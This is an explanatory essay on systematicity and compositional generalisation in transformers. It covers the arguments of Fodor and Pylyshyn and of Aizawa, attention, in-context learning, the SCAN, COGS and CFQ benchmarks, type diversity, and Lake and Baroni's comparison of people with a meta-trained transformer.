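# In-context learning and compositional reasoning in transformers as tests of systematic generalisation

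## Systematicity and learning from examples in the input

In-context learning is the ability of a trained neural network to perform a new task from examples or instructions in its input, without any change to the network. It is best known from large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. Nearly all of these are transformers, a network design from 2017. Compositional reasoning means working out something new from familiar parts and the rules that combine them, as a person does on first hearing "purple cow". To test both together, researchers give a model a few solved examples from an invented language, ask about a combination that is not among them, and check whether the answer follows the language's rules.

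Suppose "wib" stands for RED, "tol" stands for BLUE, and "wib zup" stands for RED RED. Most people would say that "tol zup" stands for BLUE BLUE, taking "zup" to double whatever comes before it. But "zup" could also mean "and then red", and a careful experimenter would add another example to rule this out. The solved examples are the study examples, the new input "tol zup" is the query, and the whole task, with its own hidden rules, is an episode. The hidden rules make up the episode's interpretation grammar, which here has two rules that name colours and one that doubles.

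People were asking whether neural networks can do this dependably almost thirty years before the transformer. In 1988, the philosopher Fodor and the psychologist Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that human thought has a property, systematicity, which the neural networks popular at the time could not explain.

### Compositionality, systematicity and productivity

An expression is compositional if its meaning depends only on the meanings of its parts and the way they combine. "Brown cow" is compositional because something is a brown cow exactly when it is brown and a cow. "Kicked the bucket", meaning "died", is not compositional, because a reader cannot work out that meaning from the meanings of "kicked" and "bucket".

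Compositionality can be a claim about languages or about people's minds, and the psychological claim matters here. Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *From Frege to ChatGPT*, explain the difference with a toy language from the philosopher Gareth Evans. It has ten names and ten predicates, which make a hundred possible sentences. One speaker might know the twenty words and a rule for joining them, while another might have memorised all hundred sentences with their meanings. Both would behave identically on those sentences. One can tell them apart by teaching each a sentence with a new name and seeing who then understands that name with the other nine predicates. Tests of compositional generalisation in neural networks work in much the same way, by checking whether a network can handle new combinations of known parts according to the rules that combine them.

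Systematicity means that the ability to handle some combinations comes with the ability to handle structurally related ones. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn contrast this with learning a language from a huge phrase book. Someone who learned this way could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. They concede that vocabulary is like the phrase book, because a person can know "cat" without knowing "deciduous conifer".

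The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa (2020), in *Some theoretical and empirical background to Fodor's systematicity arguments*, reads the link between the two sentences about John and the girl as a counterfactual, meaning that a person would not have the capacity for one without also having the capacity for the other. This does not hold for every pair of sentences. Somebody who has never heard of Mary can think that John loves John but not that John loves Mary. A fair test of systematicity therefore has to make sure that the learner knows all the parts first.

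Productivity is the ability to handle expressions longer or more deeply nested than any seen before. The usual illustration is the nursery rhyme about the house that Jack built, where the sentence is still English however many animals are added.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

Their target was connectionism, the project of explaining the mind with networks of simple units that pass activation to one another along weighted connections. The argument has been through many restatements. Following the reconstruction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, and leaving productivity aside, it runs roughly like this:

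1. Thought is systematic, and this is no accident. It is a law of psychology that minds come this way.
2. A good theory of the mind has to explain why the law holds. Being consistent with it is not enough.
3. The law follows if the mind works on symbols that have a combinatorial syntax, using operations sensitive to that syntax, and no other explanation is available.
4. A network of associations between unstructured nodes can be systematic or unsystematic, so the bare idea of such a network does not explain the law.
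5. So a connectionist must either build a network that implements a symbol system, in which case the symbol system does the explaining, or leave systematicity a mystery.

The evidence for the law is mostly everyday observation. We don't meet native speakers who can say "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn extended the claim to animals, and were prepared to bet that no creature can learn to pick the picture where the square is larger than the triangle and yet never learn the reverse. They also argued partly from productivity, but that argument requires the idealisation that a finite person has unlimited capacity. David Rumelhart and James McClelland, two leading connectionists, had already rejected this idealisation, pointing to how badly people cope with sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". The argument from systematicity reaches the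 same conclusion without it.

The symbolic explanation has two parts. The first is a combinatorial syntax, in which complex representations literally contain simpler ones and get their meaning from those parts and their arrangement. If "John loves the girl" is a noun phrase, a verb and another noun phrase, and "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases, then "the girl loves John" and "John loves John" are also sentences. The second is a set of structure-sensitive operations, which apply to a representation because of its form, regardless of what it is about. Fodor and Pylyshyn imagine a machine that writes P on its tape whenever something of the form "P and Q" appears there. The same operation works whether P and Q are single letters or long formulas.

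A network in which a node labelled "A and B" excites a node labelled "A" can also infer A from "A and B". But the labels only help people read the diagram. The "A and B" node has no parts, and the network needs a separate connection to infer C from "C and D". Training sets the weights according to what tends to occur together, so a network might infer P from "P and Q and R" but not from "P and Q". Which premises it can simplify might even depend on something irrelevant, such as the day it acquired them. Fodor and Pylyshyn think real minds never have gaps like these.

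Some connectionists had suggested solving this problem with finer-grained units that stand for a thing in a role, so that the thought that John loves Mary becomes the set {John-agent, loves, Mary-patient}. Adding the thought that Bill hates Sally gives a set of six units, but the same six would encode John loving Sally and Bill hating Mary. Making the units more specific can remove the confusion, but then the number of basic units approaches the number of sentences in the language. Giving the units an internal syntax can also remove it, but the result is a symbol system again.

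None of this shows that a neural network cannot be systematic, and Fodor and Pylyshyn did not think it did. They accepted that a network can implement a Turing machine, the abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, and therefore any symbol system. They also granted that someone could choose to build only networks that can represent "b loves a" whenever they can represent "a loves b". They objected that nothing in the theory would require this choice. They wanted a mechanism that enforces systematicity and would explain how nature produces only systematic minds. The dispute is therefore about whether the theory guarantees systematicity, and showing that a particular network behaves systematically does not settle it.

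Critics have attacked nearly every step of the argument. Some, including Johnson in *On the Systematicity of Language and Thought* (2004), deny that the law is true or that it holds as widely as the argument needs. Others, such as Paul Smolensky, defended a middle way, in which a pattern of activity across many units encodes a structured whole. Its constituents are not literal parts of the pattern, but suitable operations can recover them. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied that such patterns cannot reproduce the symbol theory's explanation of systematic inference, and David Chalmers and others disagreed. Chalmers also had a more general worry, reported by Russin and colleagues, that the argument against networks relies only on basic features that all networks share, including those that implement symbol systems. If the argument worked, it would show that these networks are unsystematic too,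 which nobody believes.

### Aizawa's objection

Aizawa (1997), in *Explaining Systematicity*, compared Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument with similar explanatory arguments from the history of science. He agreed with them that connectionism does not explain systematicity, but concluded that their standard was so high that the symbol theory they favoured did not meet it either.

In *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026) retell the central example, a Turing machine whose symbols are the words John, Mary, Jane, loves, hates and fears. Its program allows it to write "John loves Mary", "John loves Jane" and "Mary loves Jane", but none of the three reversals. The machine is compositional because the meanings and order of a sentence's parts determine the meaning of the whole. Yet it can represent John's loving Mary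 without being able to represent Mary's loving John.

A grammar can have rules that work on structure without being systematic. Phillips (2007), in *Kenneth Aizawa, The Systematicity Arguments, Studies in Brain and Mind*, a review of Aizawa's book on the subject, gives a small grammar in which a sentence becomes "Subject loves Object", and Subject and Object can each become either John or Mary. This grammar can produce both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". If Subject could only become John, the rules would still work on structure, but the grammar could no longer produce "Mary loves John". The original grammar is systematic because both slots accept the same names, but a grammar's slots don't have to.

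Adding recursion, which lets rules apply to their own output, does not by itself guarantee systematicity. A recursive grammar with negation guarantees that anyone who can represent a sentence can also represent its negation, and the negation of that. But someone who can represent a sentence about John and Mary may still be unable to represent the same sentence with the two names swapped.

Aizawa draws a comparison with Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the Earth at the centre. Mercury and Venus never appear opposite the Sun in the sky. Ptolemy could accommodate this by stipulating that the two planets' main circles stay lined up with the Sun, but his system would have worked just as well without that alignment. Copernicus needed no such stipulation, because planets whose orbits lie inside the Earth's cannot appear opposite the Sun. By that standard, "both slots accept the same names" is an added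 stipulation, and so is "build only systematic networks". Aizawa (2003) remarks that readers see how badly the rival theory fares while the classical one escapes similar scrutiny.

The symbol theory's assumption that subjects and objects belong to one category, the noun phrase, has some support. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite evidence that children never go through a stage of treating the two differently. Aizawa's 2020 paper also credits the theory with economy. If one construction takes any name in either place, it follows without further assumption that the thoughts that come together are also related in meaning. I think this leaves the symbol theory ahead on simplicity, but without the guarantee that was supposed to decide the matter.

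If neither design guarantees systematicity, training is an obvious candidate for what produces it. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) sensibly argue that a single network with compositional abilities would not refute the 1988 argument, but a method that reliably produces such networks through ordinary learning would contradict its main point. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni claimed in 2023 to have such a method, but Woydt and colleagues disagree.

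### How a transformer works

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each one with an embedding, a long list of numbers (a vector) learned in training. It also needs information about each token's position, because attention alone does not account for order and would treat "John loves Mary" the same as "Mary loves John".

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new vector for every position from the vectors in the layer below. Within a layer, attention moves information between positions, and the rest of the computation handles each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token that could come next. To write a longer answer, it adds a token to the text and runs again.

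Attention happens in units called heads, several to a layer. A head has three matrices of learned weights, and it multiplies the vector at each position by each matrix to get a query, a key and a value. (This query has nothing to do with the query of an episode. The clash of terms is unfortunate and well established.) Loosely, the query encodes what kind of information is relevant at that position, the key encodes what kind is available there, and the value is the content that gets passed on. The whole operation fits on one line:

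$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, one row for each position. The product QKᵀ is a table of scores in which row i, column j holds the dot product of the query at position i with the key at position j. This score is large when the two match. Dividing by the square root of d, the dimension of the key vectors, keeps the scores from growing with d. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total for the row, giving positive weights that add up to one. Multiplying by V gives each position a weighted average of the values.

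Suppose an attention head links verbs to their subjects and the input is "The girl loves". In a language model, each position draws only on itself and earlier positions, so the query at "loves" is compared with three keys. If d is 4 and the scores are 0 for "The", 4 for "girl" and 2 for "loves", dividing by √d = 2 gives 0, 2 and 1. The softmax turns these into weights of about 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, so the output at "loves" is mostly the value from "girl".

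The designer of a transformer fixes the attention formula, and training determines what the queries, keys and values encode. Training could produce an attention head that finds the subject of any verb, or one that does so only for common verbs and familiar nouns. Russin and colleagues therefore judge that transformers have no built-in sensitivity to constituent structure and still largely have the features that worried Fodor and Pylyshyn.

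### In-weights and in-context learning

A transformer can learn to handle something new in two ways. In-weights learning stores information in the network's parameters during training. The training program compares the model's predictions with the tokens that follow, adjusts every weight slightly to make the right token more probable, and repeats this many times. In-context learning happens after training, with the weights frozen. When the input includes an example showing that "wib" stands for RED and the model answers accordingly, only the input and the vectors computed from it have changed. The model therefore retains nothing about "wib" once the example is removed.

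Learning from examples in the input fits awkwardly with Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 account of neural networks, in which the weights are the only memory apart from the units' initial activity. They also argued that a Turing machine can be given more tape and remain the same machine, whereas giving a network more memory means adding units, which makes it a different network. A transformer given a longer input has more keys and values to draw on, but its weights stay the same. In that respect its input is a little like tape, up to the maximum length the model accepts, though a model trained on short inputs may not handle long ones well.

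In-context and in-weights learning are easy to confuse in an experiment. If the study examples use English words with their usual meanings, a model may give the right answer from its weights without using the examples. Nonsense words whose meanings change between episodes prevent this. If "wib" means RED in one episode and BLUE in the next, the weights can't store a fixed meaning, and the model has to get it from the study examples. The weights can still store a procedure for doing that, and the ability to learn in context is itself a product of in-weights learning.

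### A new query in a familiar episode

Researchers call a test out-of-distribution when it differs from the training data in some stated way. Here it can differ at two levels, the query and the whole episode. The query "tol zup" is new relative to its study examples because none of them combines those two words, but the episode may still be typical of the training episodes. If a network has trained on thousands of episodes in which some word doubles what comes before it, its weights may already hold most of the solution. It then only has to work out which word does the doubling this time and which colours go with the other words.

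An episode's exact sequence of symbols can be new to the network even though the episode differs from a training episode only in its labels. For example, a task might have a vocabulary of eight nonsense words and six colours, with each episode using four of the words for four different colours and three of the others for three operations. The same three operations can then appear under 604,800 different labellings (25,200 ways to assign the colours times 24 ways to name the operations). A training set could leave out nearly all of these labellings and still show the network everything about the operations.

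Woydt and colleagues checked for this in the episodes that Lake and Baroni used. They compared the operations themselves, ignoring which colour went with which word and what each operation was called. Of 200 validation episodes, 179 had a combination of operations that was already present among the 100,000 training episodes. They argue that a network could do well on such episodes by memorising patterns of operations and reading the labels off the study examples. The overlap does not establish whether the network did so.

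Familiar episodes can still test systematicity. Evans's speaker, who hears one sentence with a new name and understands the other nine, also works within a grammar they have known for years, and that is a standard case of human systematicity. Success on new queries in typical episodes is evidence that a network can recombine parts it has just met, within a family of rules it has trained on. Testing whether the ability reaches further requires an unusual episode. For example, the episode might contain an operation that training never included, such as reversing a sequence, or nest its rules more deeply than any training episode did.

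Experimenters who train small networks generate every training episode, so they can check whether any resembled a given test episode. This is harder with large language models. Their training text is vast and often unpublished, so an outsider can seldom show that it contained nothing like the test episode.

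## SCAN and COGS, benchmarks with a fixed training set

In the older way of testing neural networks for systematicity, researchers generate one dataset from one set of rules, train a network on part of it, and test the network on combinations they left out of the training set. There are no episodes and the input contains no study examples, so anything the network has learned about the rules is stored in its weights.

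### SCAN

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands in simplified English, each paired with a sequence of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" is paired with LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. "Opposite left" adds two left turns before the jump, "thrice" repeats the walk, and "and" joins the two parts in order. The commands use thirteen words, the outputs use six actions, and the grammar has no recursion.

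They trained recurrent networks, an older design that reads its input one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. Trained on a random 80% of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of the rest right, and training on only 4% still gave about 93%. But a random split is a weak test, because even a training set with 2% of the commands already contained every test command that did not join two others with "and" or "after".

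The "add jump" split is harder. The training set contains "jump" only as a command on its own, but it contains "walk", "run" and "look" in every combination. The test commands combine "jump" with other words, as in "jump twice", and the best network got 1.2% of them right. Yet when Lake and Baroni did the same with "turn left", networks reached 90%. The action LTURN appears all over the training outputs, because "walk left" means LTURN WALK, whereas JUMP appears in only one item. The networks apparently needed to see an action in many contexts before they could use it in a new one.

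The network also made some strange errors despite its 90% accuracy. In the run that Lake and Baroni examined closely, it could follow "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that real minds don't have this kind of gap.

Lake and Baroni conceded that one isolated example of "jump" gives a network little reason to treat jumping as the same sort of action as walking, so they added combinations with "jump" to the training set. Adding eight raised accuracy on the remaining combinations to 38.3%, sixteen to 77.8% and thirty-two to 88.4%. The networks could generalise, but their accuracy rose gradually with more examples, whereas a learner that had grasped the rule would have needed very few.

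SCAN's length split tests productivity by training on commands that need at most 22 actions and testing on commands that need 24 to 48. The best network got 20.8% right, and 60.2% when the experimenters stopped it from ending its answers too early, so ending too early explains much of the failure but not all of it.

A year later, Baroni co-wrote *Jump to Better Conclusions* (Bastings et al., 2018), which argued that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation. The actions in its outputs depend very little on one another, so simple models can do well without composing anything in an interesting way.

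### COGS

Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, built a test closer to natural language. The network reads an English sentence and writes its logical form, a formula that spells out who did what. "A hedgehog ate the cake" becomes:

`*cake(x4); hedgehog(x1) AND eat.agent(x2,x1) AND eat.theme(x2,x4)`

The numbers are word positions, counting from zero, and the asterisk marks "the". The formula describes an eating event at position 2, with the hedgehog as the one who eats (the agent) and the cake as the thing eaten (the theme). In the training set, "hedgehog" is only ever a subject. The test sentence "The baby liked the hedgehog" therefore needs a known word in a new position:

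`*baby(x1); *hedgehog(x4); like.agent(x2,x1) AND like.theme(x2,x4)`

COGS has 21 kinds of gap like this, with 1,000 test sentences for each. Eighteen test lexical generalisation, the use of a known word in a new position. The other three test structural generalisation, the use of a phrase structure in a new position. In one of these, training includes phrases like "the cake on the plate" only as objects, and the test uses them as subjects, as in "The cake on the table burned." The other two nest clauses or prepositional phrases more deeply than any training sentence.

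Kim and Linzen trained two kinds of recurrent network and a small transformer, with an encoder that reads the whole sentence and a decoder that writes the formula one symbol at a time. All three networks scored 96–99% on new sentences of the familiar kinds. On the 21 gaps, the transformer scored 35% and the recurrent networks 32% and 16%. These figures are exact-match accuracy, the share of outputs correct in every symbol, and they varied a good deal between runs that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training examples.

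Accuracy on the three structural cases was at or near zero. A transformer five times larger did no better overall. Showing each held-out word in 100 training examples instead of one improved accuracy on the lexical cases, but this remedy does not apply to the structural ones.

### Changing the transformer

Kim and Linzen concluded that higher accuracy would require a stronger built-in preference for structure than transformers and recurrent networks have. The 2022 paper *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* takes a similar view and describes lexical generalisation in COGS as learning to fill fixed templates. A network that has learned the template for "someone ate something" can put "hedgehog" in either slot, but a sentence with a new structure needs a template that was not in the training data.

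Transformers vary in design, though, and the details affect the result. In *Making Transformers Solve Compositional Tasks*, Ontañón, Ainslie and colleagues (2021) trained small transformers on twelve datasets and varied one design choice at a time, including how to encode each token's position. The original transformer encodes absolute positions ("fifth word"), and later designs often encode relative ones ("two words to the left"). With relative encodings, including between decoder and encoder, accuracy on adding numbers longer than those in training rose from 0.5% to 98.8%. Accuracy on SCAN hardly changed, and no transformer in the study got more than 2% on the add-jump split.

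On COGS, other changes helped more. A mechanism for copying tokens straight from the input raised accuracy from 17.7% to 52%, with all of the gain on lexical cases. The largest gain came from having the model give each word five labels, including its role and which other word it depends on, instead of writing a formula. A fixed program then assembled the formula from the labels. The best version scored 78.4%. It got 30% of the sentences with modified subjects right, 68% of those with deeply nested prepositional phrases and 23% of those with deeply nested clauses.

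Ontañón and colleagues suggest that the encoder may be able to analyse a new structure even when the decoder cannot write out the result. That counts against a flat claim that transformers cannot generalise structurally. But the labelling scheme gives the model part of the solution by fixing in advance what kind of analysis it must produce, and 30% is still far from systematic.

Some differences between studies may come from even smaller choices. Ontañón and colleagues could not reproduce some of their own results in another software library until they matched its default settings for the starting weights and for where the network rescales its activations. They also cite Csordás and colleagues, who found that accuracy on new combinations keeps rising after training accuracy has reached its ceiling. Kim and Linzen ended training once performance on familiar kinds of sentence stopped improving,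 so longer training may have improved their networks' accuracy on new combinations.

### Are the structural tests fair?

A network can also fail because its training data doesn't determine the right answer. In *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) define a fair split between training and test data using a hypothetical learner. This learner evaluates each expression step by step up a tree and memorises the output of each step for each input in a lookup table. A split is fair if the learner gets every test item right.

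Their small example uses statements of the form "if P then Q", where P and Q are each true or false and Q is preceded by either "not" or a dummy word that changes nothing. That makes eight statements. Four well-chosen ones cover "if–then" with all four pairs of truth values, and "not" and the dummy word with both values, so the lookup learner can evaluate the other four. If "if–then" had never occurred with two false parts, the learner could not determine its value in that case from the data.

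By this standard, "hedgehog" in object position is fair, because the meanings of all simple noun phrases have the same form and the table already has an entry for that form. "The cake on the table" as a subject is unfair, because its meaning has a different form, which the step that joins a subject to a verb phrase has never received. In 2025, Ahmad Jabbar, Cleo Condoravdi and Christopher Potts went further and argued that the COGS test with modified subjects is not a well-posed problem. They found that the test becomes easier once some of its sentences are in the training set, and that language models have no trouble with it if they were already trained on ordinary text containing the structure.

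Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) reply in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* that these results show the structural cases are harder, not that they are ill-posed. They also point out that Geiger and colleagues define a property sufficient for fairness but then mistakenly call it a minimal requirement. A training set that fills the whole lookup table is certainly fair, but others might be too. People understand sentences whose subjects have a structure they have probably never encountered, so Moisio and colleagues think it reasonable to expect the same of a model.

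The point about sufficiency seems right. The comparison with people is weaker, because an adult reader has met thousands of kinds of subject, while the COGS training set has only names and simple noun phrases as subjects. Unfairness cannot fully explain these failures. Geiger and colleagues built provably fair datasets for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and standard networks still failed. Only networks with a tree structure designed for the task did well, and even they made mistakes.

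### Surface details of the output

The COGS training set also contains patterns unrelated to meaning. Prepositional phrases never occur in subjects, so a low-numbered variable such as x1 almost never has one attached to it. A network that learns this regularity will give wrong answers on the test. Wu, Manning and Potts (2023), in *ReCOGS*, argued that such incidental details undermine COGS as a test of whether models compute meanings.

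To break the patterns, they added filler words such as "um" to the training sentences and moved some phrases to the front, as in "The box in the tent Emma was sold." This raised accuracy on modified subjects from 0% to 20.5%. They also added participial phrases, such as "a man painting the spaceship", to both subjects and objects. Accuracy reached 24.7% when the logical form had a separate label for these phrases, and 82.7% when it used the label that COGS already has for prepositional phrases.

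Moisio and colleagues object that the last change defeats the purpose of the test. Once "painting" and "on" have the same kind of meaning, the network has effectively seen prepositional phrases in subjects during training, and only the words are new.

They also tested whether the 24.7% result came from breaking up the patterns in word order and numbering. If it did, putting participial phrases only in subjects should work just as well, since that is where the patterns hurt accuracy. In their replication, accuracy was 32.0% with the phrases in both positions and 0.2% with the phrases only in subjects, a gap too large for surface patterns to explain.

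### Type diversity

Moisio and colleagues' explanation is that COGS trains the network on too few kinds of noun phrase. They define the type diversity of a category as the number of constructors (single rules or words) that build its members. "A cat" and "the mice" come from one noun-phrase constructor, and "a cat on a mat" from another. COGS has about 400 nouns but only three constructors for noun phrases: names, simple nouns, and nouns with a prepositional phrase. A network that sees many kinds of noun phrase as both subjects and objects should be more likely to treat all noun phrases as interchangeable, including a kind it has seen only as an object.

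They tested this by adding constructors to COGS one after another, never putting the test structure itself in the subject position. They counted an answer as correct if it contained the right terms in any order. Each addition enlarged the training set, so they also built a control that enlarged the original set by 60%, using copies of its sentences with different words. Accuracy was essentially unchanged, at 1.7% against 2.1%. The table gives mean accuracy on modified subjects over 12 runs, with the standard deviation. Each row includes the additions from the rows above it.

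| Training set | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| COGS, enlarged with reworded sentences | 1.7% (±1.7) |
| + participial phrases in subjects ("a dog eating a bone") | 6.2% (±4.3) |
| + participial phrases in objects | 16.8% (±8.5) |
| + adjectives | 26.0% (±13.7) |
| + relative clauses ("a mouse that walked") | 55.4% (±18.2) |
| + plural nouns | 69.3% (±12.7) |
| + more verb tenses | 73.3% (±10.2) |
| + two artificial noun-phrase structures | 92.4% (±1.9) |

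The tenses are a second control. They add variety to verbs but not to noun phrases, and the gain from them is well within the noise, as the hypothesis predicts. The last row is less convincing than the earlier rows. An artificial phrase such as "the dog a2 a deck" has the same shape as "the dog on a deck" and a very similar logical form, so the network has a smaller generalisation to make.

This experiment covers only one of the three structural cases. Moisio and colleagues set aside the two that involve deeper nesting because the correct answers contain variable names that never occur in training, which makes the cases practically impossible for these models. Kim and Linzen had doubted that this was the main problem, because only 0.5% of the errors on these cases had the right structure with the wrong numbers, while in 90.3% the network ended its output too early.

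To compare lexical and structural generalisation on equal terms, Moisio and colleagues generated 120 versions of SCAN, nearly all of about the same size. In each, they held out one verb ("jump"), one verb-phrase pattern ("opposite") and one larger pattern that reorders three verb phrases. They used nonsense words to vary how many other constructors (verbs or patterns) of each kind the training set contained. The transformer scored about 0–3% on a held-out constructor when the training set had few others of its kind, and 60–90% when it had many. Lexical and structural cases improved in much the same way. This is strong evidence that the structural cases looked so much harder because the data lacked variety, more than because of anything about structure itself. It also fits an earlier result by Patel and colleagues (2022), who nearly solved the add-jump split by adding more verbs.

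More variety does not always help, however. At a fixed dataset size, more constructors of one kind leave fewer examples of each. With 90 extra verbs in the training set, adding 90 extra verb-phrase patterns lowered accuracy on "jump" from 93% to 76%. Moisio and colleagues also tried SLOG, an extension of COGS with questions and relative clauses. Greater variety and a cleaner output format together raised average accuracy on it from 27.7% to only 47.7%. Accuracy on subjects containing a relative clause rose from 0% to only 1.8% with the extra noun phrases. Moisio and colleagues do not claim that variety alone would bring transformers to human level.

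### Compound divergence

Type diversity conflicts with an earlier way of measuring how hard a compositional test is. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, introduced CFQ, a set of 239,357 English questions, most of them about films and the people who make them, which a model must translate into database queries. They call the rules that generate an example its atoms, and the combinations of rules its compounds. If "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" are in the training set, then "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" contains familiar atoms in a new compound. A good test keeps the atoms as similar as possible between training and test and makes the compounds as different as possible. They measure the second difference with compound divergence:

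$$D_C = 1-\sum_k p_k^{0.1}\,q_k^{0.9}$$

Here p and q are the shares of compound k in the training and test sets, weighted to avoid counting overlapping compounds twice. Identical distributions give 0, and distributions with no compounds in common give 1. Because the exponent on p is small, whether a compound occurs in training matters much more than how often. For example, a compound that makes up half of the test set adds 0.5 to the sum if it also makes up half of the training set, about 0.40 if it makes up only 5% of the training set, and nothing if it is absent.

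Keysers and colleagues found that accuracy falls steeply as compound divergence rises. With about 100,000 training examples, a transformer scored over 98% on a random split but under 20% at a divergence of 0.7. Tsarkov, Tihon and colleagues (2020), in *-CFQ*, extended the test to nearly 900,000 examples. More data helped, but even at a divergence of 0.2 the error rate stayed about ten times higher than on a random split. They kept model size and the amount of training fixed, so a larger model might have done better.

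In Moisio and colleagues' versions of SCAN, accuracy rises with compound divergence, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.96. Their test set stays fixed and contains none of the constructors added to training. Each addition therefore makes the two sets less alike, which raises the divergence, but it also gives the network more to generalise from. In Keysers and colleagues' experiments, where accuracy fell as divergence rose, a higher divergence mostly meant that the test contained more combinations missing from training.

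Compound divergence can therefore rise either because the test is harder or because the training data is richer. This counts against Keysers and colleagues' broader suggestion that compound divergence captures the core difficulty of compositional generalisation, though it doesn't overturn the results on CFQ.

### Tasks where the steps interfere

In SCAN, "walk" contributes the same action regardless of the words around it, and the command states which actions to perform and in what order. Qi, Ye and Bian (2026) argue in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* that both features remove much of the difficulty of combining known parts. Their alternative, TranSGrid, gives a transformer two 6×6 grids of digits and asks for a sequence of moves that turns the first into the second. Any sequence that produces the second grid counts as correct. The moves shift or swap rows and columns,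 or rotate small blocks, so a later move can undo or hide the effect of an earlier one.

The largest of Qi and colleagues' seven models solved 79.6% of ordinary held-out puzzles but only 55.3% of a set built to contain more interference between moves, and 15.8% of the hardest part of that set. The gap remained for puzzles no longer than those in training. When the researchers changed these puzzles so that moves acted on separate parts of the grid, the model solved 78.4% of them.

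They also tried supplying every move except the last, to imitate the way a SCAN command spells out its steps. The model then reached 65.3%, or 78.4% if any of its eight best answers counted. They take this as evidence that working out the steps from the goal is a large part of the difficulty. But a model that produces one move instead of up to twelve also has fewer chances to make a mistake, so the comparison doesn't cleanly isolate the cause.

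Like the rules of SCAN and COGS, TranSGrid's moves are fixed and learned in training, so none of these benchmarks tests whether a transformer can pick up new rules from examples in its input and then combine them. Lake and Baroni's 2017 paper suggested that networks could learn to do this by training in many environments governed by similar rules. In 2023 they developed this idea into meta-learning for compositionality (MLC), which trains one network on many episodes, each with its own interpretation grammar. Networks trained this way got nearly all of the lexical cases in SCAN and COGS right, but still failed the structural cases in COGS.

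## Lake and Baroni's comparison of a meta-trained transformer with people

Arguments about human systematicity had mostly rested on thought experiments, which left open how systematically people apply rules they have just encountered. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) taught the same invented language to people and a small transformer and compared their answers, including their mistakes.

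### The invented language

The language has seven nonsense words. Four of them name colours: "dax" is RED, "wif" is GREEN, "lug" is BLUE and "zup" (a doubling word in the earlier example) is YELLOW. The other three act on the words next to them:

$$\begin{aligned}[\![u_1\ \text{fep}]\!] &\to [\![u_1]\!]\,[\![u_1]\!]\,[\![u_1]\!]\\ [\![u_1\ \text{blicket}\ u_2]\!] &\to [\![u_1]\!]\,[\![u_2]\!]\,[\![u_1]\!]\\ [\![x_1\ \text{kiki}\ x_2]\!] &\to [\![x_2]\!]\,[\![x_1]\!]\end{aligned}$$

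The double brackets mean "the output for". The letter u stands for a single colour word, and x for any string of words. "Fep" triples the colour before it, so "dax fep" gives RED RED RED. "Blicket" puts the colour after it between two copies of the colour before it, so "wif blicket dax" gives GREEN RED GREEN. "Kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it, so "dax kiki lug" gives BLUE RED.

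In "wif blicket dax kiki lug", "kiki" applies last because it is the only word that can take a whole phrase. It swaps the output of "wif blicket dax" on its left (GREEN RED GREEN) with that of "lug" on its right (BLUE), giving BLUE GREEN RED GREEN. Combining "dax kiki lug" into BLUE RED first, then putting that between two GREENs, would give GREEN BLUE RED GREEN, which the language doesn't allow. Learners could find this out because the instruction was one of their study examples.

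### How people did

Thirty people in the United States took part online. Each saw 14 study examples and answered 10 queries by arranging coloured circles. Each of the first three stages taught one function from two demonstrations, and the fourth combined the functions. The study examples stayed on the screen during the test so participants didn't have to memorise them. The researchers shuffled the words and colours for each person, and offered two unused colours to discourage guessing by elimination.

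The design resembles SCAN's add-jump split. "Zup" appeared in the study examples only on its own, but it appeared in every query. The hardest queries also needed more circles than any study example. For instance, "zup blicket wif kiki dax fep" gives six circles (RED RED RED YELLOW GREEN YELLOW), while the longest study output had four.

After Lake and Baroni excluded five people who had failed attention checks, the remaining 25 gave exactly the right answer 80.7% of the time. Even someone who knew that an answer had two circles would be right only 2.8% of the time by guessing at random. Lake, Linzen and Baroni had already published the same data in more detail in *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions* (2019). Accuracy was 83–88% on the stages with a single function and 76.0% on the stage that combined them. It was 72.5% on the two six-circle queries.

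These figures exclude a participant's answers from any stage whose study examples they failed to reproduce, which leaves only 20 people in the last stage. Without exclusions, overall accuracy was 72.0%. People can clearly learn new rules from a few examples and combine them, but they make many mistakes even with the examples in front of them.

In 24.4% of the mistakes, people translated one word into one circle, as though "fep" were a colour like "dax". Lake and Baroni call this the one-to-one bias. In 23.3% of the errors on instructions with "kiki", people applied "kiki" without reversing anything, so that "dax kiki lug" came out as RED BLUE. Lake and Baroni call this preference for keeping the outputs in the same order as the words iconic concatenation.

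To see these biases without the influence of examples, Lake and Baroni asked another 29 people to guess the outputs for seven instructions, such as "fep fep" and "fep wif". Eighteen people followed the one-to-one pattern, and 23 kept the order of the words. All but two gave every instruction a different output, which fits a third bias, mutual exclusivity, the assumption that different words have different meanings. Seventeen followed all three biases perfectly.

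### Where the training method came from

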